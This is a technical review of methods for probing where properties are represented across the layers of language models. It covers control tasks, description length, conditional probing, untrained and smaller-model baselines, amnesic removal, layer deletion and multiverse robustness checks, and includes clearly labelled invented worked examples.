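*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) varied the texts while keeping the probing method the same. The model was OLMo-2 1B, which has 16 layers and published checkpoints from throughout its training. The standard moral dataset has 240 pairs, such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman", where one word reveals the answer. The compositional dataset has 200 pairs in which the moral judgement depends on a combination of milder words, such as a person lying to her parents to protect her younger brother or to humiliate him.

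There were also datasets for sentiment and syntax. The table shows how well a bag-of-words classifier did on each, the training step at which the probe's mean accuracy over all layers first reached 0.70, and that mean at step 36,000:

| Dataset | Bag-of-words accuracy | Step at which the mean reached 0.70 | Mean accuracy at step 36,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard moral | 0.86 | 1,000 | 0.960 |
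| Sentiment | 0.80 | 2,000 | 0.976 |
| Compositional moral | 0.63 | 5,000 | 0.769 |
| Syntax | 0.59 | 6,000 | 0.774 |

The order of the steps exactly matches the order of bag-of-words accuracy, so it may reflect how easily the label can be predicted from single words. Reblitz-Richardson makes the same point and doesn't treat the order as evidence that the model learns moral composition later.

The results by layer also depend on the dataset. After step 4,000, accuracy on the standard dataset was high at all 16 layers. On the compositional dataset, the best layer settled between 8 and 10 for the rest of the observed training. At the final checkpoint, after far more training, it was layer 7, with an accuracy of 0.858. A researcher who used only one of the datasets would conclude that the model represents morality either at every layer or mainly in the middle layers, depending on which dataset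 they chose.

This doesn't show that the standard property peaks earlier, because its curve is close to the ceiling throughout and its peak means little. The concentration in the middle layers is also only partial, since a mean of 0.769 requires many other layers to be well above chance. The datasets differ in sentence length as well as composition. The compositional sentences have 8 to 20 words, while "She betrayed the woman" has four, so the informative word in a compositional sentence makes up a smaller part of the average given to the probe.

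Reblitz-Richardson has good evidence that the compositional probe detects more than individual words. The pairs come in four constructions, which vary the motive, the target, the consequence or the roles. The probe averaged 0.848 accuracy when trained on three constructions and tested on the fourth, which shares almost none of the decisive words, compared with 0.598 for the bag-of-words classifier. But the layer curve shows accuracy within the dataset, where word cues can still help. Plotting accuracy on the held-out construction by layer would show more directly where the composition becomes readable.

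For the 0.63 in the table, Reblitz-Richardson scored the bag-of-words classifier by its accuracy or by 1 minus its accuracy, whichever was higher, and kept both halves of each pair in the same fold. This scoring treats a consistently wrong classifier as informative, which is sensible if opposite labels can push accuracy below chance. But the score can't fall below 0.5, so guessing averages slightly more than that. On a single construction with 50 pairs, guessing would average about 0.54 to 0.56, close to the lowest reported value of 0.57.

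### Which token the probe reads

Two studies can use the same texts and still give their probes different data, because each text has many activations per layer. For example, a probe might detect whether a text mentions an animal, and one of the texts might be "The deer ran across the road". A probe at "deer" needs only the word vector. A probe at "road" can succeed only after attention has brought in information about the deer. A probe on the average over all tokens has information about the deer from the start, but only as one of six words. The property is equally simple in all three cases, but the probe at "road" will place it deeper in the model. Bogdan's filler texts had the same effect on a larger scale.

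Recent studies differ in which tokens they probe. Wang and colleagues read the last token, *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* averages over all tokens, and Bogdan usually reads the word that completes the relation. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026), which probes Llama 3 models for analogies, averages over the relevant span of text. It also tried max pooling, which takes the highest value of each coordinate across the tokens, and found qualitatively similar trends. Both methods combine the whole span, so this comparison doesn't show what a probe at a single token would find.

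Averaging word vectors discards word order, which later layers can restore because attention mixes information about position into each activation. Scores for properties that depend on order will therefore always start at chance and rise. Averaging may also limit the score at every layer. Reblitz-Richardson notes that the compositional and syntax probes both levelled off near 0.77, and that this could be a limit of averaging rather than of the model.

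The other side effect is that an average that includes a start marker with a massive activation depends on the text's length. A coordinate with a value of 1,000 at the start marker and about 0 elsewhere averages 100 in a text of ten tokens and 91 in a text of eleven. If texts in one class tend to be a word longer, a probe can use this difference, but only at the layers where the massive activation exists. The result could look like a property that appears in the early layers and fades near the end.

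*Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* avoids this by leaving out start markers, end markers and padding before averaging. In a model without a start marker, the first word can have the massive activation instead, so it is worth leaving that word out too and checking whether the curve changes.

To compare properties, a researcher should choose the token position before looking at the curves and make it as similar as possible across the texts. One way is to end every text with the same short phrase and read its last token. Information about every property then has to reach the same token, although a long phrase may itself move the peaks to deeper layers. Repeating the analysis with an average over the original words shows whether the order of the properties depends on where the probe reads them.

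## Baselines, control labels and interventions

Even with clean folds and well-chosen texts, a probe's score can have more than one source. A part-of-speech probe may detect a grammatical category that the model has computed, or it may recognise the word "table" and have learned from its training data that this word is usually a noun. If words are easier to recognise at some layers than at others, this alone can change which layer scores highest. Researchers have tried to separate these possibilities by training the probe on arbitrary labels or by comparing the model with an untrained or smaller one. They have also changed the model's activations to see whether its output gets worse.

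### Arbitrary labels for words

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can achieve by recognising words. For part of speech, they built control labels as follows:

1. List every distinct word in the corpus.
2. Draw a random tag for each word, using the frequencies of the real tags. "Table" might become an adverb.
3. Give every occurrence of the word the same tag, whatever the sentence.
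4. Train the same kind of probe on these labels and score it on held-out sentences.

The model has no reason to represent these tags, so a probe can only predict them by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real labels minus the accuracy on the control labels. Hewitt and Liang calculated it for the two upper layers of ELMo, and for an untrained recurrent network that received ELMo's word vectors. With linear probes, the results were:

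| Activations | Real labels | Control labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

Accuracy is 0.6 points higher at layer 1, but selectivity is 5.4 points higher at layer 2. An MLP gave the same reversal, with 97.3% accuracy and a selectivity of 4.5 at layer 1, and 97.0% and 8.8 at layer 2. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read at layer 1, and that the probe uses it to predict the part of speech. They don't conclude that layer 2 represents parts of speech better.

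On their second task, finding each word's syntactic parent, the simpler of the two probes was more selective on layer 1 (6.7) than on layer 2 (6.2), so their statement that layer 2 is more selective across all their probes isn't quite true.

### Objections to selectivity

Layer 2 has the higher selectivity only because its control accuracy is 6.0 points lower, and its accuracy on the real labels is also lower. A layer can therefore gain selectivity by losing information about which word it represents, without representing the part of speech any better. In an extreme case, a layer with 90% accuracy on real labels and 50% on control labels would have a selectivity of 40, higher than that of either ELMo layer.

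This objection is weaker when the researcher uses selectivity to choose a probe for one layer, because every probe then receives the same information about words. On ELMo's layer 1, the MLP was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe, but its selectivity was 4.5, compared with 26.0 for the linear probe. Reducing the MLP to 10 hidden units raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by 0.1 points. Dropout, a common regularisation method, did not reliably improve selectivity.

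Choosing a selective probe doesn't settle which layer is better. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, point out that the tuned probe still scored very similarly on the two layers (97.3% and 97.0%).

Control labels also require words that occur in both training and test data. In Bogdan's single-object test, each object has one text, so a probe can't learn the arbitrary label of a held-out object. Control accuracy would be at chance at every layer, and the selectivity curve would just be the accuracy curve moved down. For his word pairs, control labels would be more useful as a check for leakage. If both orders of a pair share an arbitrary label and the probe predicts it above chance, the probe is recognising pairs from its training data.

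Shuffling labels between texts can catch a mistake in the scoring, but unlike Hewitt and Liang's labels, it doesn't measure the probe's capacity. Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, trained linear probes for concepts such as ambition and envy on every layer of Llama-3-8B and six other models. In one control, they randomised the labels of the training and validation texts and tested the probe on the original test set. A probe trained this way should score about 50% however powerful it is, because its training labels follow no consistent rule.

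Abdelwahab and colleagues also limited the probes' capacity by compressing each activation to a few principal components (the directions in which activations vary most). Probes with fewer than 80 parameters still achieved good accuracy, although Llama's activations have 4,096 coordinates. This is good evidence that the concepts are easy to read from the activations. It is less reliable for comparing layers, because the components with the most variance may contain the concept at one layer and miss it at another.

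### Description length

Voita and Titov propose replacing accuracy with the number of bits needed to communicate the labels. A sender and a receiver both have the activations, but only the sender has the labels. In the online version of the method, they agree on a type of probe and a training procedure, and then proceed in blocks:

1. The sender transmits the first block of labels without any compression.
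2. Both train the same probe on all labels transmitted so far.
3. The sender uses the probe's probabilities to encode the next block. A label with probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so a confident correct prediction is cheap and a confident mistake is expensive.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until the receiver has all the labels.

The total description length is

L = t₁ log₂ K + Σᵢ Σⱼ −log₂ pᵢ(yⱼ | xⱼ),

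where K is the number of classes, tᵢ is the number of labels transmitted after block i, and pᵢ is the probe trained on those labels. For each i, j runs over the texts of the next block, from tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁.

Here is an invented example with 320 texts and two classes, so an uncompressed label costs 1 bit:

| Texts | Bits per label, layer 5 | Bits per label, layer 20 | Total, layer 5 | Total, layer 20 |
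|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 20 | 20 |
| 21–40 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 14 | 19 |
| 41–80 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 24 | 34 |
| 81–160 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 44 | 52 |
| 161–320 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 80 | 64 |
| All | | | 182 | 189 |

The last probe is better at layer 20, but layer 5 has the shorter description because its probe learns faster. If another 320 texts add 0.50 bits each at layer 5 and 0.30 at layer 20, the totals become 342 and 285 bits, and layer 20 has the shorter description. The ranking of layers by description length therefore depends on the size of the dataset, as Whitney and colleagues' results for ELMo also show.

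### Is description length more stable than accuracy?

Voita and Titov trained an MLP on the same part-of-speech data with five random seeds. With one seed, its accuracy was 97.48% on layer 1 and 97.31% on layer 2. With another, it was 97.38% and 97.48%, so the layer with the higher accuracy changed. The description lengths differed clearly between the layers for all five seeds. In the main run, they were 96 kilobits for layer 1 and 115 for layer 2.

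They also tried ten probe settings, with one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units. Layer 1 had a shorter description length than layer 2 in all ten, at 87 to 96 kilobits against 107 to 116. But it also had higher accuracy in all ten, at 97.5% to 97.8% against 97.0% to 97.3%. The evidence that description length orders layers more reliably than accuracy therefore comes from varying the random seed, not the probe settings.

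On the word vectors (layer 0), probes were more accurate on control labels than on real ones in eight of the ten settings, because a large enough probe can memorise arbitrary tags. But the description was always longer for the control labels. In the main run it took 302 kilobits, compared with 173 for the real ones.

A second way to calculate description length uses a Bayesian probe and counts the bits needed to transmit its weights. Voita and Titov report that the two methods agree, and they mostly do. But on seven tasks with ELMo, the Bayesian version gave layer 1 the shorter description every time, while the online version gave layer 2 a slightly shorter one for named entities (26 kilobits against 27) and relations between words (8.6 against 8.8). Accuracy was also higher for layer 2 on these two tasks.

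It is hard to know how much of this stability would remain in a study of Bogdan's size. The part-of-speech data had 950,028 training words, so even the first block, 0.1% of the data, had about 950, while Bogdan had 300 texts. With so few texts, the first probes would be close to guessing, and the total would depend on which texts come first. A researcher should average over several random orders, keeping related texts in the same block. Anyone using an SVM would also have to convert its scores to probabilities first.

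### Different encoders, different depths

Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place*, used online description length to compare BERT with two related encoders, XLNet and ELECTRA. XLNet learns to predict words in a random order, and ELECTRA learns to detect words that another model has replaced. All three have 12 layers plus the word vectors at layer 0.

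They had a good reason to avoid the mixing weights that Tenney and colleagues had used to locate tasks in BERT. A probe that learns a weight for each layer has to give a layer with small activations a large weight before it can contribute. XLNet's word vectors are much smaller than its later activations, so a large weight on them doesn't show that they contain much information. (The same problem affects an SVM with one C for all layers.)

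For each layer, Fayyaz and colleagues divided the length of the uncompressed labels by the description length. They then calculated the mean layer number, weighted by this compression score. Their appendix lists the score at every layer, from which one can calculate both the peak and the weighted mean:

| Task | BERT | XLNet | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 8 (6.5) | 6 (6.1) | 8 (6.7) |
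| Named entities | 9 (6.5) | 4 (6.0) | 6 (6.4) |
| Semantic roles | 7 (6.3) | 4 (6.0) | 7 (6.4) |
| Coreference | 9 (6.5) | 9 (6.1) | 10 (6.8) |
| Relations | 9 (6.6) | 10 (6.4) | 8 (6.7) |

The first number is the peak layer, and the number in brackets is the weighted mean. Fayyaz and colleagues conclude that linguistic knowledge is concentrated in earlier layers in XLNet than in BERT, and in deeper layers in ELECTRA. The XLNet claim holds for all five weighted means but not for every peak. The evidence for the ELECTRA claim is weaker. ELECTRA's weighted mean is deeper than BERT's on four tasks, but sometimes by less than 0.1 layers, and its peak is deeper only on coreference. A flat curve, with thirteen equal scores, would give a weighted mean of exactly 6, and these means are again close to that.

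The classical pipeline described by Tenney and colleagues places dependencies before semantic roles, but in the table semantic roles come first in all three models, by both peak and weighted mean. The two tasks use different texts, which could explain some of the difference. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that an order found with one measure or model holds for another.

### Counting only what a layer adds

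A probe on a middle layer and a probe on the word vectors may succeed on different words. Suppose a layer encodes that "book" is a verb in "book a table", but encodes nothing about words in their usual role. Most words are in their usual role, so a probe on this layer alone would do badly. Subtracting the word vectors' score would then give a negative result, even though the layer contains exactly what the word vectors lack.

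Hewitt and colleagues use conditional probing to measure what an activation adds to the word vector. They train one probe on the word vector and the activation joined together, and another on the word vector joined with zeros, then take the difference between their scores. With log loss as the score, this difference estimates the usable information in the activation beyond the word vector.

In ELMo, the usual method of subtracting a separate baseline gave 0.20 bits of part-of-speech information for layer 1 and 0.16 for layer 2. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, which halved the gap between the layers. In RoBERTa, only the part-of-speech information already available in the word vectors declined in the later layers. Conditional probing also reduced the differences between layers for dependency labels, but it did not change the trends for named entities and sentiment.

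ELMo's two layers have now had several tests on part of speech:

| Measure | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Better layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, linear probe | 97.2% | 96.6% | 1 |
| Selectivity, linear probe | 26.0 | 31.4 | 2 |
| Online description length, MLP | 96 kilobits | 115 kilobits | 1 |
| Information beyond the word vector, linear probe | 0.22 bits | 0.20 bits | 1 |

Selectivity is the only measure that favours layer 2. Conditional probing deals most directly with Hewitt and Liang's worry about word identity, because both probes receive the word, and it leaves layer 1 slightly ahead. So layer 2 probably doesn't represent parts of speech better, but the difference between the layers is smaller than it first seemed. (The last row uses different texts and coarser tags than the others.)

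For Bogdan's pairs, the baseline should contain the word vectors of both items. The conditional curve would then show where the model adds something that a linear probe couldn't get from the two words separately. But joining the vectors gives the probe more inputs without adding texts, which can make it do worse on held-out data. Hewitt and colleagues assume enough data to find a nearly optimal probe, and a few hundred texts may not be enough. The researcher should also standardise both parts of the joined vector.

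### Untrained models

An untrained model shows how much of a score comes from the input and the architecture alone. Voita and Titov kept ELMo's trained word vectors and replaced all weights above them with random ones. These are the accuracies on two of their tasks:

| Activations | Part of speech | Type of phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 91.3% | 75.9% |
| Random weights, layer 1 | 95.7% | 77.6% |
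| Trained, layer 1 | 97.8% | 86.4% |

On part of speech, the random layer achieves two thirds of the trained layer's gain over the word vectors. It mixes neighbouring words into each vector, and the probe can learn to use them. On type of phrase, the random layer achieves only about a sixth of the gain, so training matters much more there. The trained layer's advantage on part of speech was clearer in description length, which was 192 kilobits for the trained layer, 294 for the random one and 462 for the word vectors.

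Layers 1 and 2 of the random network had nearly identical description lengths on every task, so a difference between these layers in the trained network has to come from training.

The same comparison would show how much of Bogdan's gap between single objects and pairs comes from attention alone. A randomly initialised Llama with the trained word vectors still mixes tokens through attention, but its layers have learned nothing about farms or tractors. If its curve for pairs also rose only at around layer 10, the late peak would be weak evidence of abstraction. If the curve were flat from the first layer, token mixing alone would not explain the trained model's late peak.

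### A smaller model reading the same prompts

A smaller trained model is a stricter baseline for checking whether a model's activation reflects its own behaviour or just the prompt. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) tested this on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the larger of Bogdan's two models. The 100 prompts were mildly inappropriate requests, such as for a message with an unkind premise. Llama responded to 42 of them with a request for clarification. The study used a logistic regression probe on the activation at the last prompt token to predict whether Llama would respond this way.

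Balanced accuracy was 0.63 at layer 0 and 0.74 at layer 20, and stayed between 0.83 and 0.87 from layer 36 to 76. Jalal-Kamali then trained the same kind of probe on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which was given the same prompts but had not written the responses. That probe reached 0.72, presumably because some prompts are more ambiguous than others and a small model's activations reflect this too.

The large model's probe beat all 200 runs of a permutation test from layer 16 on, so the behaviour seems decodable from that layer. But at layer 20 the probe's score of 0.74 is hardly better than the small-model baseline of 0.72. A clear advantage over the baseline appears only later, by layer 36.

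With 42 and 58 prompts in the two classes, the standard errors are about 3.5 percentage points at the large model's peak and 4.5 for the small model. The large model's 14-point advantage is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain. The small model's figure comes from the deepest layer Jalal-Kamali probed, so the advantage would shrink if an earlier layer did better. He also acknowledges that the large model may simply represent the prompts in more detail.

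### Removing a property from one layer

All these baselines leave open whether the model uses the property. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this in BERT by removing properties from its activations:

1. Train a linear SVM to predict the property at one layer.
2. Remove from every activation the directions that the SVM used.
3. Train a new SVM on what is left and remove its directions too. Repeat until the SVM is within one percentage point of always guessing the commonest class.
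4. Let the model continue from the changed activations and measure how well it predicts words.

Because removing any direction can do damage, they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. These are the results at the last layer, where BERT normally predicts 94% of the words correctly (it could see the words in this test):

| Property | Probe accuracy (commonest class) | Directions removed, of 768 | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
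|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Dependency labels | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

Part of speech clearly matters for predicting words. The start of a phrase is easy to decode, but removing this information does no harm at this layer. The test is nearly uninformative for dependency labels because the method removed almost the whole activation, and random removal did almost as much damage. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal, although six properties are too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

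Elazar and colleagues then removed each property from one layer at a time. When BERT could see the word, removing part of speech did the most damage at layer 11, where it lowered performance by 41 points more than random removal did. When the word was hidden, as in BERT's training, removal did the most damage around layer 3 and at layer 12. For named entities, the most important layer was 11 with the word visible and 4 with it hidden. The most important layer therefore depends on the model's task as well as on the property. The layer 11 result for part of speech also conflicts with Tenney and colleagues' pipeline, in which part of speech comes first.

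However, later layers can repair some of the damage done at a layer, so the damage does not directly measure how much that layer uses the property. With visible words, removing part of speech from one of the first seven layers lowered later probe scores by 6 to 13 points, compared with 17 to 46 points for removal from a later layer. Layer 11 may therefore seem important partly because only one layer remains to restore the information. The hidden-word results also fit this explanation, because later layers barely recovered from removal at layer 2, which is close to the layer where removal did the most damage.

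### When probing and removal disagree

A probe for part of speech can peak at layer 5 even if removing that property does the most damage at layer 11. The property may be easiest to decode at layer 5 and then stay in the residual stream until a later layer uses it. It may also remain decodable after the model stops using it. In Elazar and colleagues' hidden-word test, removing information about where phrases start did the most damage at layers 5 and 7, so BERT may use this information in the middle layers and only carry it afterwards. Removal can therefore refute the claim that a model relies on a property most at the layer where a probe peaks, but not the weaker claim that the property is easiest to decode there.

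Removal also relies on a trained classifier, so it has most of the same problems. The SVM only finds linear directions, and it may also remove properties correlated with the target. It removes different numbers of directions for different properties, so Elazar and colleagues warn against comparing the properties' importance. With 300 texts in 3,072 dimensions, the SVM might drop to chance on held-out texts after a few rounds only because the sample is too small to find the remaining directions. The property would then seem to be gone even though the model could still use it.

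An estimated direction can vary with the prompts used to estimate it. Jalal-Kamali split the 100 prompts in half and used each half to estimate a direction for asking for clarification. The two directions had a cosine of 0.82 with the difference of means but only 0.29 with a ridge-regularised version, although both methods separated held-out prompts about equally well.

### Deleting and swapping layers

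Researchers can avoid trained classifiers by intervening on whole layers. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single layers from language models or swapped neighbouring ones, without retraining. The models kept 72% to 95% of their original prediction accuracy after most of these changes. They were most sensitive to changes in the layers at the beginning and end, and robust to changes in the middle.

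This is hard to reconcile with a strict hierarchy in which each middle layer needs the finished result of the one before it. It is compatible with a looser hierarchy in which groups of layers have different roles and several layers within a group do similar work. Lad and colleagues propose four broad stages. They measured overall word prediction, though, so their results don't show at what depth properties such as edibility or relatedness are represented. A small loss after removing a layer also doesn't prove that the layer does nothing, since other layers may compensate.

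A study of layer order could combine the two approaches by deleting one layer at a time and measuring how well the model does on separate tasks, such as completing "An apple is something you can" and solving analogies. If deleting layers 2 to 7 mainly harmed the first task and deleting layers 10 to 15 mainly harmed the second, this would support Bogdan's hierarchy without a trained probe. The early layers would be hard to test because deleting them may harm every task.

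### Recent interventions and layer order

Jalal-Kamali followed up his probe with two interventions on the 70B model. In the first, he added the clarification direction to the layer 40 activations while the model responded to held-out prompts. As he varied the strength from strongly negative to strongly positive, the share of responses that asked for clarification rose from 0% to 86%, compared with 40% when nothing was added.

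Removing the direction from the residual stream reduced requests for clarification from 21 to 9 of 50 prompts in one half of the data and from 23 to 5 in the other. Removing a random direction left them at 19 and 23. These results provide strong evidence, which the probe alone could not, that the model uses the direction.

However, these results don't show at which layers the model uses the direction. He added it only at layer 40, so the effect can't be compared across depths. Removing it at a single layer would test that layer, but later layers can restore it, so he removed it at all 80. This gives the clearest effect but doesn't show which layers matter. A reasonable compromise is to remove the direction from a block of perhaps ten neighbouring layers, move the block through the model, and repeat with random directions. Even then, blocks near the end of the model have fewer layers after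 them that could restore the direction.

Almeida and colleagues' experiments with inserted activations give more direct evidence about order. They support a loose ordering of concepts by breadth but don't show whether relations come before analogies. Testing that would require the same kind of experiment on Bogdan's texts.

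## A complete robustness check, worked through with numbers

Checking one choice at a time can miss interactions. Two classifiers may agree on the order of layers with 2,000 balanced texts but disagree when only 10% of the texts are positive. To find this out, a researcher has to run combinations of choices. A specification is one complete combination, covering classifier, settings, data, split and score. Social scientists call the practice of running all defensible specifications and reporting every result multiverse analysis. Short, Breznau and colleagues (2026), in *Multicurious*, give a general guide to it. For layer hierarchies, the steps are:

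1. Write down the claimed order, the rule for finding each peak, and the result that would refute the claim.
2. Fix the texts, the labels, the token position and the groups of related texts.
3. List the defensible specifications, with a reason for every exclusion.
4. Run them all.
5. Count how often the order holds, and find out which choice causes the reversals.

The first three steps should come before anyone looks at a layer curve. Short and colleagues recommend preregistering the list of specifications, because a researcher who writes it afterwards could leave out those with unwelcome results.

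### Thirty-six specifications

All numbers in this example are invented. A researcher claims that in a 32-layer model, past tense peaks before positive sentiment, and sentiment before sarcasm. For each property, she has 1,200 texts with the property and 2,160 without it, in five grouped folds. Every text ends in the same short phrase, and the probe reads its last token. She considers these options defensible:

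- Classifier: a linear SVM with C tuned at each layer, a difference of means, or a small MLP
- Scaling: standardising each coordinate, or dividing the whole layer by one number
- Training texts: 120, 480 or 1,920
- Share of positives among the training texts: 50% or 10%

This gives 3 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 36 specifications. With three properties, 32 layers and five folds, she has to train 17,280 probes, not counting any tuning. She scores all of them by AUROC on the same held-out texts, so the class balance changes only the training. These are the peak layers for eight of the specifications:

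| Classifier | Scaling | Training texts | Positives | Tense | Sentiment | Sarcasm | Order holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | standardised | 1,920 | 50% | 6 | 14 | 21 | yes |
| SVM | standardised | 120 | 50% | 5 | 13 | 17 | yes |
| SVM | standardised | 120 | 10% | 6 | 15 | 11 | no |
| Difference of means | standardised | 1,920 | 10% | 6 | 14 | 18 | yes |
| Difference of means | one number | 1,920 | 10% | 7 | 16 | 15 | no |
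| Difference of means | standardised | 480 | 10% | 6 | 15 | 13 | no |
| MLP | standardised | 1,920 | 50% | 4 | 11 | 19 | yes |
| MLP | one number | 120 | 50% | 5 | 14 | 12 | no |

Tense peaks first in all 36 specifications. Sentiment peaks before sarcasm in only 24 of them, so the full order holds in 67%. To find the cause of the 12 reversals, she counts separately for each option:

| Option | Order holds |
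|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 9 of 12 |
| Difference of means | 6 of 12 |
| MLP | 9 of 12 |
| Standardised | 14 of 18 |
| Divided by one number | 10 of 18 |
| 120 training texts | 3 of 12 |
| 480 training texts | 10 of 12 |
| 1,920 training texts | 11 of 12 |
| 50% positives | 15 of 18 |
| 10% positives | 9 of 18 |

Training size matters most, since nine of the 12 reversals occur with 120 texts. Class balance also has a large effect. Together, these two choices determine how many positive texts the probe learns from:

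| Positive training texts | 12 | 48 | 60 | 192 | 240 | 960 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order holds (of 6) | 0 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 6 |

The order holds in 7 of 18 specifications with up to 60 positive examples and in 17 of 18 with more than 60. This is likely because the deeper layers are best for detecting sarcasm, but a probe needs more examples to find it there than at layer 11 or 12.

The difference of means gives the claimed order in just 6 of 12 cases, but it does worse than the SVM only when there are at least 480 texts and 10% of them are positive (1 of 4, against 4 of 4 for the SVM). With balanced classes, the two give the claimed order equally often. It is worth checking pairs of options like this before blaming a single one.

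A count of the reversals also doesn't show how large they are. A specification curve, introduced in *Specification curve analysis* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2020), plots the results in order of size and marks under each one the options that produced it. Here the plot would show the sarcasm peak minus the sentiment peak, which ranges from −4 to 8 layers in the eight rows above.

### Why 67% is not a p-value

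If sentiment and sarcasm had the same best depth, either could come first by chance. With 36 independent specifications, the probability of getting the claimed order at least 24 times would be about 3%, which looks significant.

But the specifications are far from independent, because they all use activations from the same model and draw on the same texts. If the sarcastic texts happen to favour layer 20, most specifications will favour it too. In the extreme case where all 36 always agree, chance alone would produce 36 out of 36 half the time.

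The share also depends on which specifications the researcher includes. If she added a training size of 7,680 texts and the order held in all 12 new specifications, the share would rise to 36 of 48, or 75%. If she instead dropped the smallest size, it would be 21 of 24, or 88%. Short and colleagues warn against treating a result as more likely to be correct because it occurs in more specifications.

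The method of Simonsohn and colleagues includes a joint test, which Short and colleagues describe as checking whether, for example, the median result is more extreme than expected if the true effect were zero in every specification. For a layer order, the bootstrap is simpler. Repeating all 36 specifications 1,000 times would take over 17 million probes, so it is more realistic to bootstrap one main specification, chosen in advance, and perhaps one or two others.

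### Which specifications should count

An indefensible specification should not count against a claim, because its result reflects a mistake in the method. Suppose a critic adds six specifications that use an SVM on raw activations with the same C at every layer. If the order failed in all six, the share would drop from 67% to 57%. But the strength of regularisation in such an SVM changes with depth, so a different order would not be surprising. For the same reason, the researcher could not count these specifications in her favour if the order held.

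The check should also leave out duplicates. The difference-of-means classifier makes the same predictions on raw activations as on activations all divided by the same number, so including both would count six results twice.

Sometimes two options are fine separately but not together. For example, Short and colleagues note that an aggressive rule for removing outliers may be indefensible in a small sample with a complex model. In the invented study, combining 120 training texts with 10% positives gives the probe only 12 positives, which a reviewer could reasonably object to. Without the six specifications that combine these options, the order holds in 24 of 30, or 80%. The researcher needs to decide in advance whether to exclude them, because all six reverse the order and excluding them afterwards would look suspicious.

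The main criticism of multiverse analysis is that researchers treat choices as arbitrary when they are not. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, point out that there is little guidance on how to tell which choices are arbitrary. They distinguish decisions between equivalent options, decisions between non-equivalent options, and uncertain cases, for which they recommend an openly exploratory analysis. Two options can both be common in the literature and still answer different questions, in which case an average over the two may answer neither question.

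This is a serious problem for probing because linear probes and MLPs measure different things. If the claim is about linear readability, the 12 MLP specifications belong in a separate analysis. Separating them makes little difference in the example, where the order holds in 15 of the 24 linear specifications (63%) and 9 of the 12 MLP specifications (75%).

Short and colleagues reply that these are two separate judgements. The researcher first collects every specification that is defensible on its own, then keeps only those that are equivalent for the question at hand. The second step is unnecessary for finding out why published results disagree, because the literature contains all of these methods. Short and colleagues acknowledge that judging equivalence remains partly subjective, and that some researchers doubt whether different analyses can ever be equivalent. For layer hierarchies, the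 breakdown by option is therefore more useful than the overall share, because readers can ignore the row for any option they reject.

### Three verdicts

The thresholds in this rule are conventions, and a researcher can choose stricter ones in advance. The rule applies to each pair of properties separately.

- The order survives if it holds in at least 90% of the defensible specifications and in at least 75% of those with any given option, and also in at least 95% of the bootstrap samples for the main specification.
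- The order holds only under stated conditions if it fails this test overall but passes it within a group of specifications that share a condition, such as balanced classes. There should be a reason why the condition matters, and the order should hold again on new texts.
- The data cannot decide if neither applies.

If the reverse order passes the first test, it is the reverse order that survives, and the claim is refuted.

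Suppose the main specification in the example is the SVM with standardised activations and 1,920 balanced texts. Tense peaks before each of the other properties in at least 990 of 1,000 bootstrap samples, so the finding that it peaks first holds. Sentiment peaks before sarcasm in 970 samples, but in only 24 of the 36 specifications, which is too few for the first verdict. The order holds in all 12 specifications with balanced classes and at least 480 training texts. The researcher can claim this order under these conditions once she has confirmed it on new texts, which she needs because 36 results can be grouped in many ways and some group will often look consistent by chance.

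If sentiment had come first in only 640 of the 1,000 bootstrap samples, the data would not be enough to establish the order, even though all 12 specifications agree. They would then agree mostly because they all use the same texts.

### Four robustness checks in a published study

Few probing studies run a full grid. Eger and colleagues combined every classifier with every training size but left out class balance, partly because of the computation required. More often, studies vary one choice at a time, as *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (September 2026) does in an appendix. In this study, Gemma-2-9B continued a chain of reasoning that contained an inserted error. The probes predicted whether the model would ignore the error, correct it or follow it to a wrong answer.

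| Choice | What changed | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Folds | random instead of grouped by question | less than 2 percentage points |
| Token position | one of three positions left out | a drop of at most 1.8 points |
| Sample size | 5,000 examples instead of 2,000 | within 3 points |
| Class balance | largest class 45% of examples instead of 67% | still 13 to 29 points above always guessing the largest class |

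The last subsample is called balanced, but its classes are unequal, in the same proportions as in the full data. The four checks are good evidence that the probes detect something about the model's behaviour, but they all test changes in accuracy, and none shows whether the best layer moved. If accuracy is similar across layers, even changes this small could move it.

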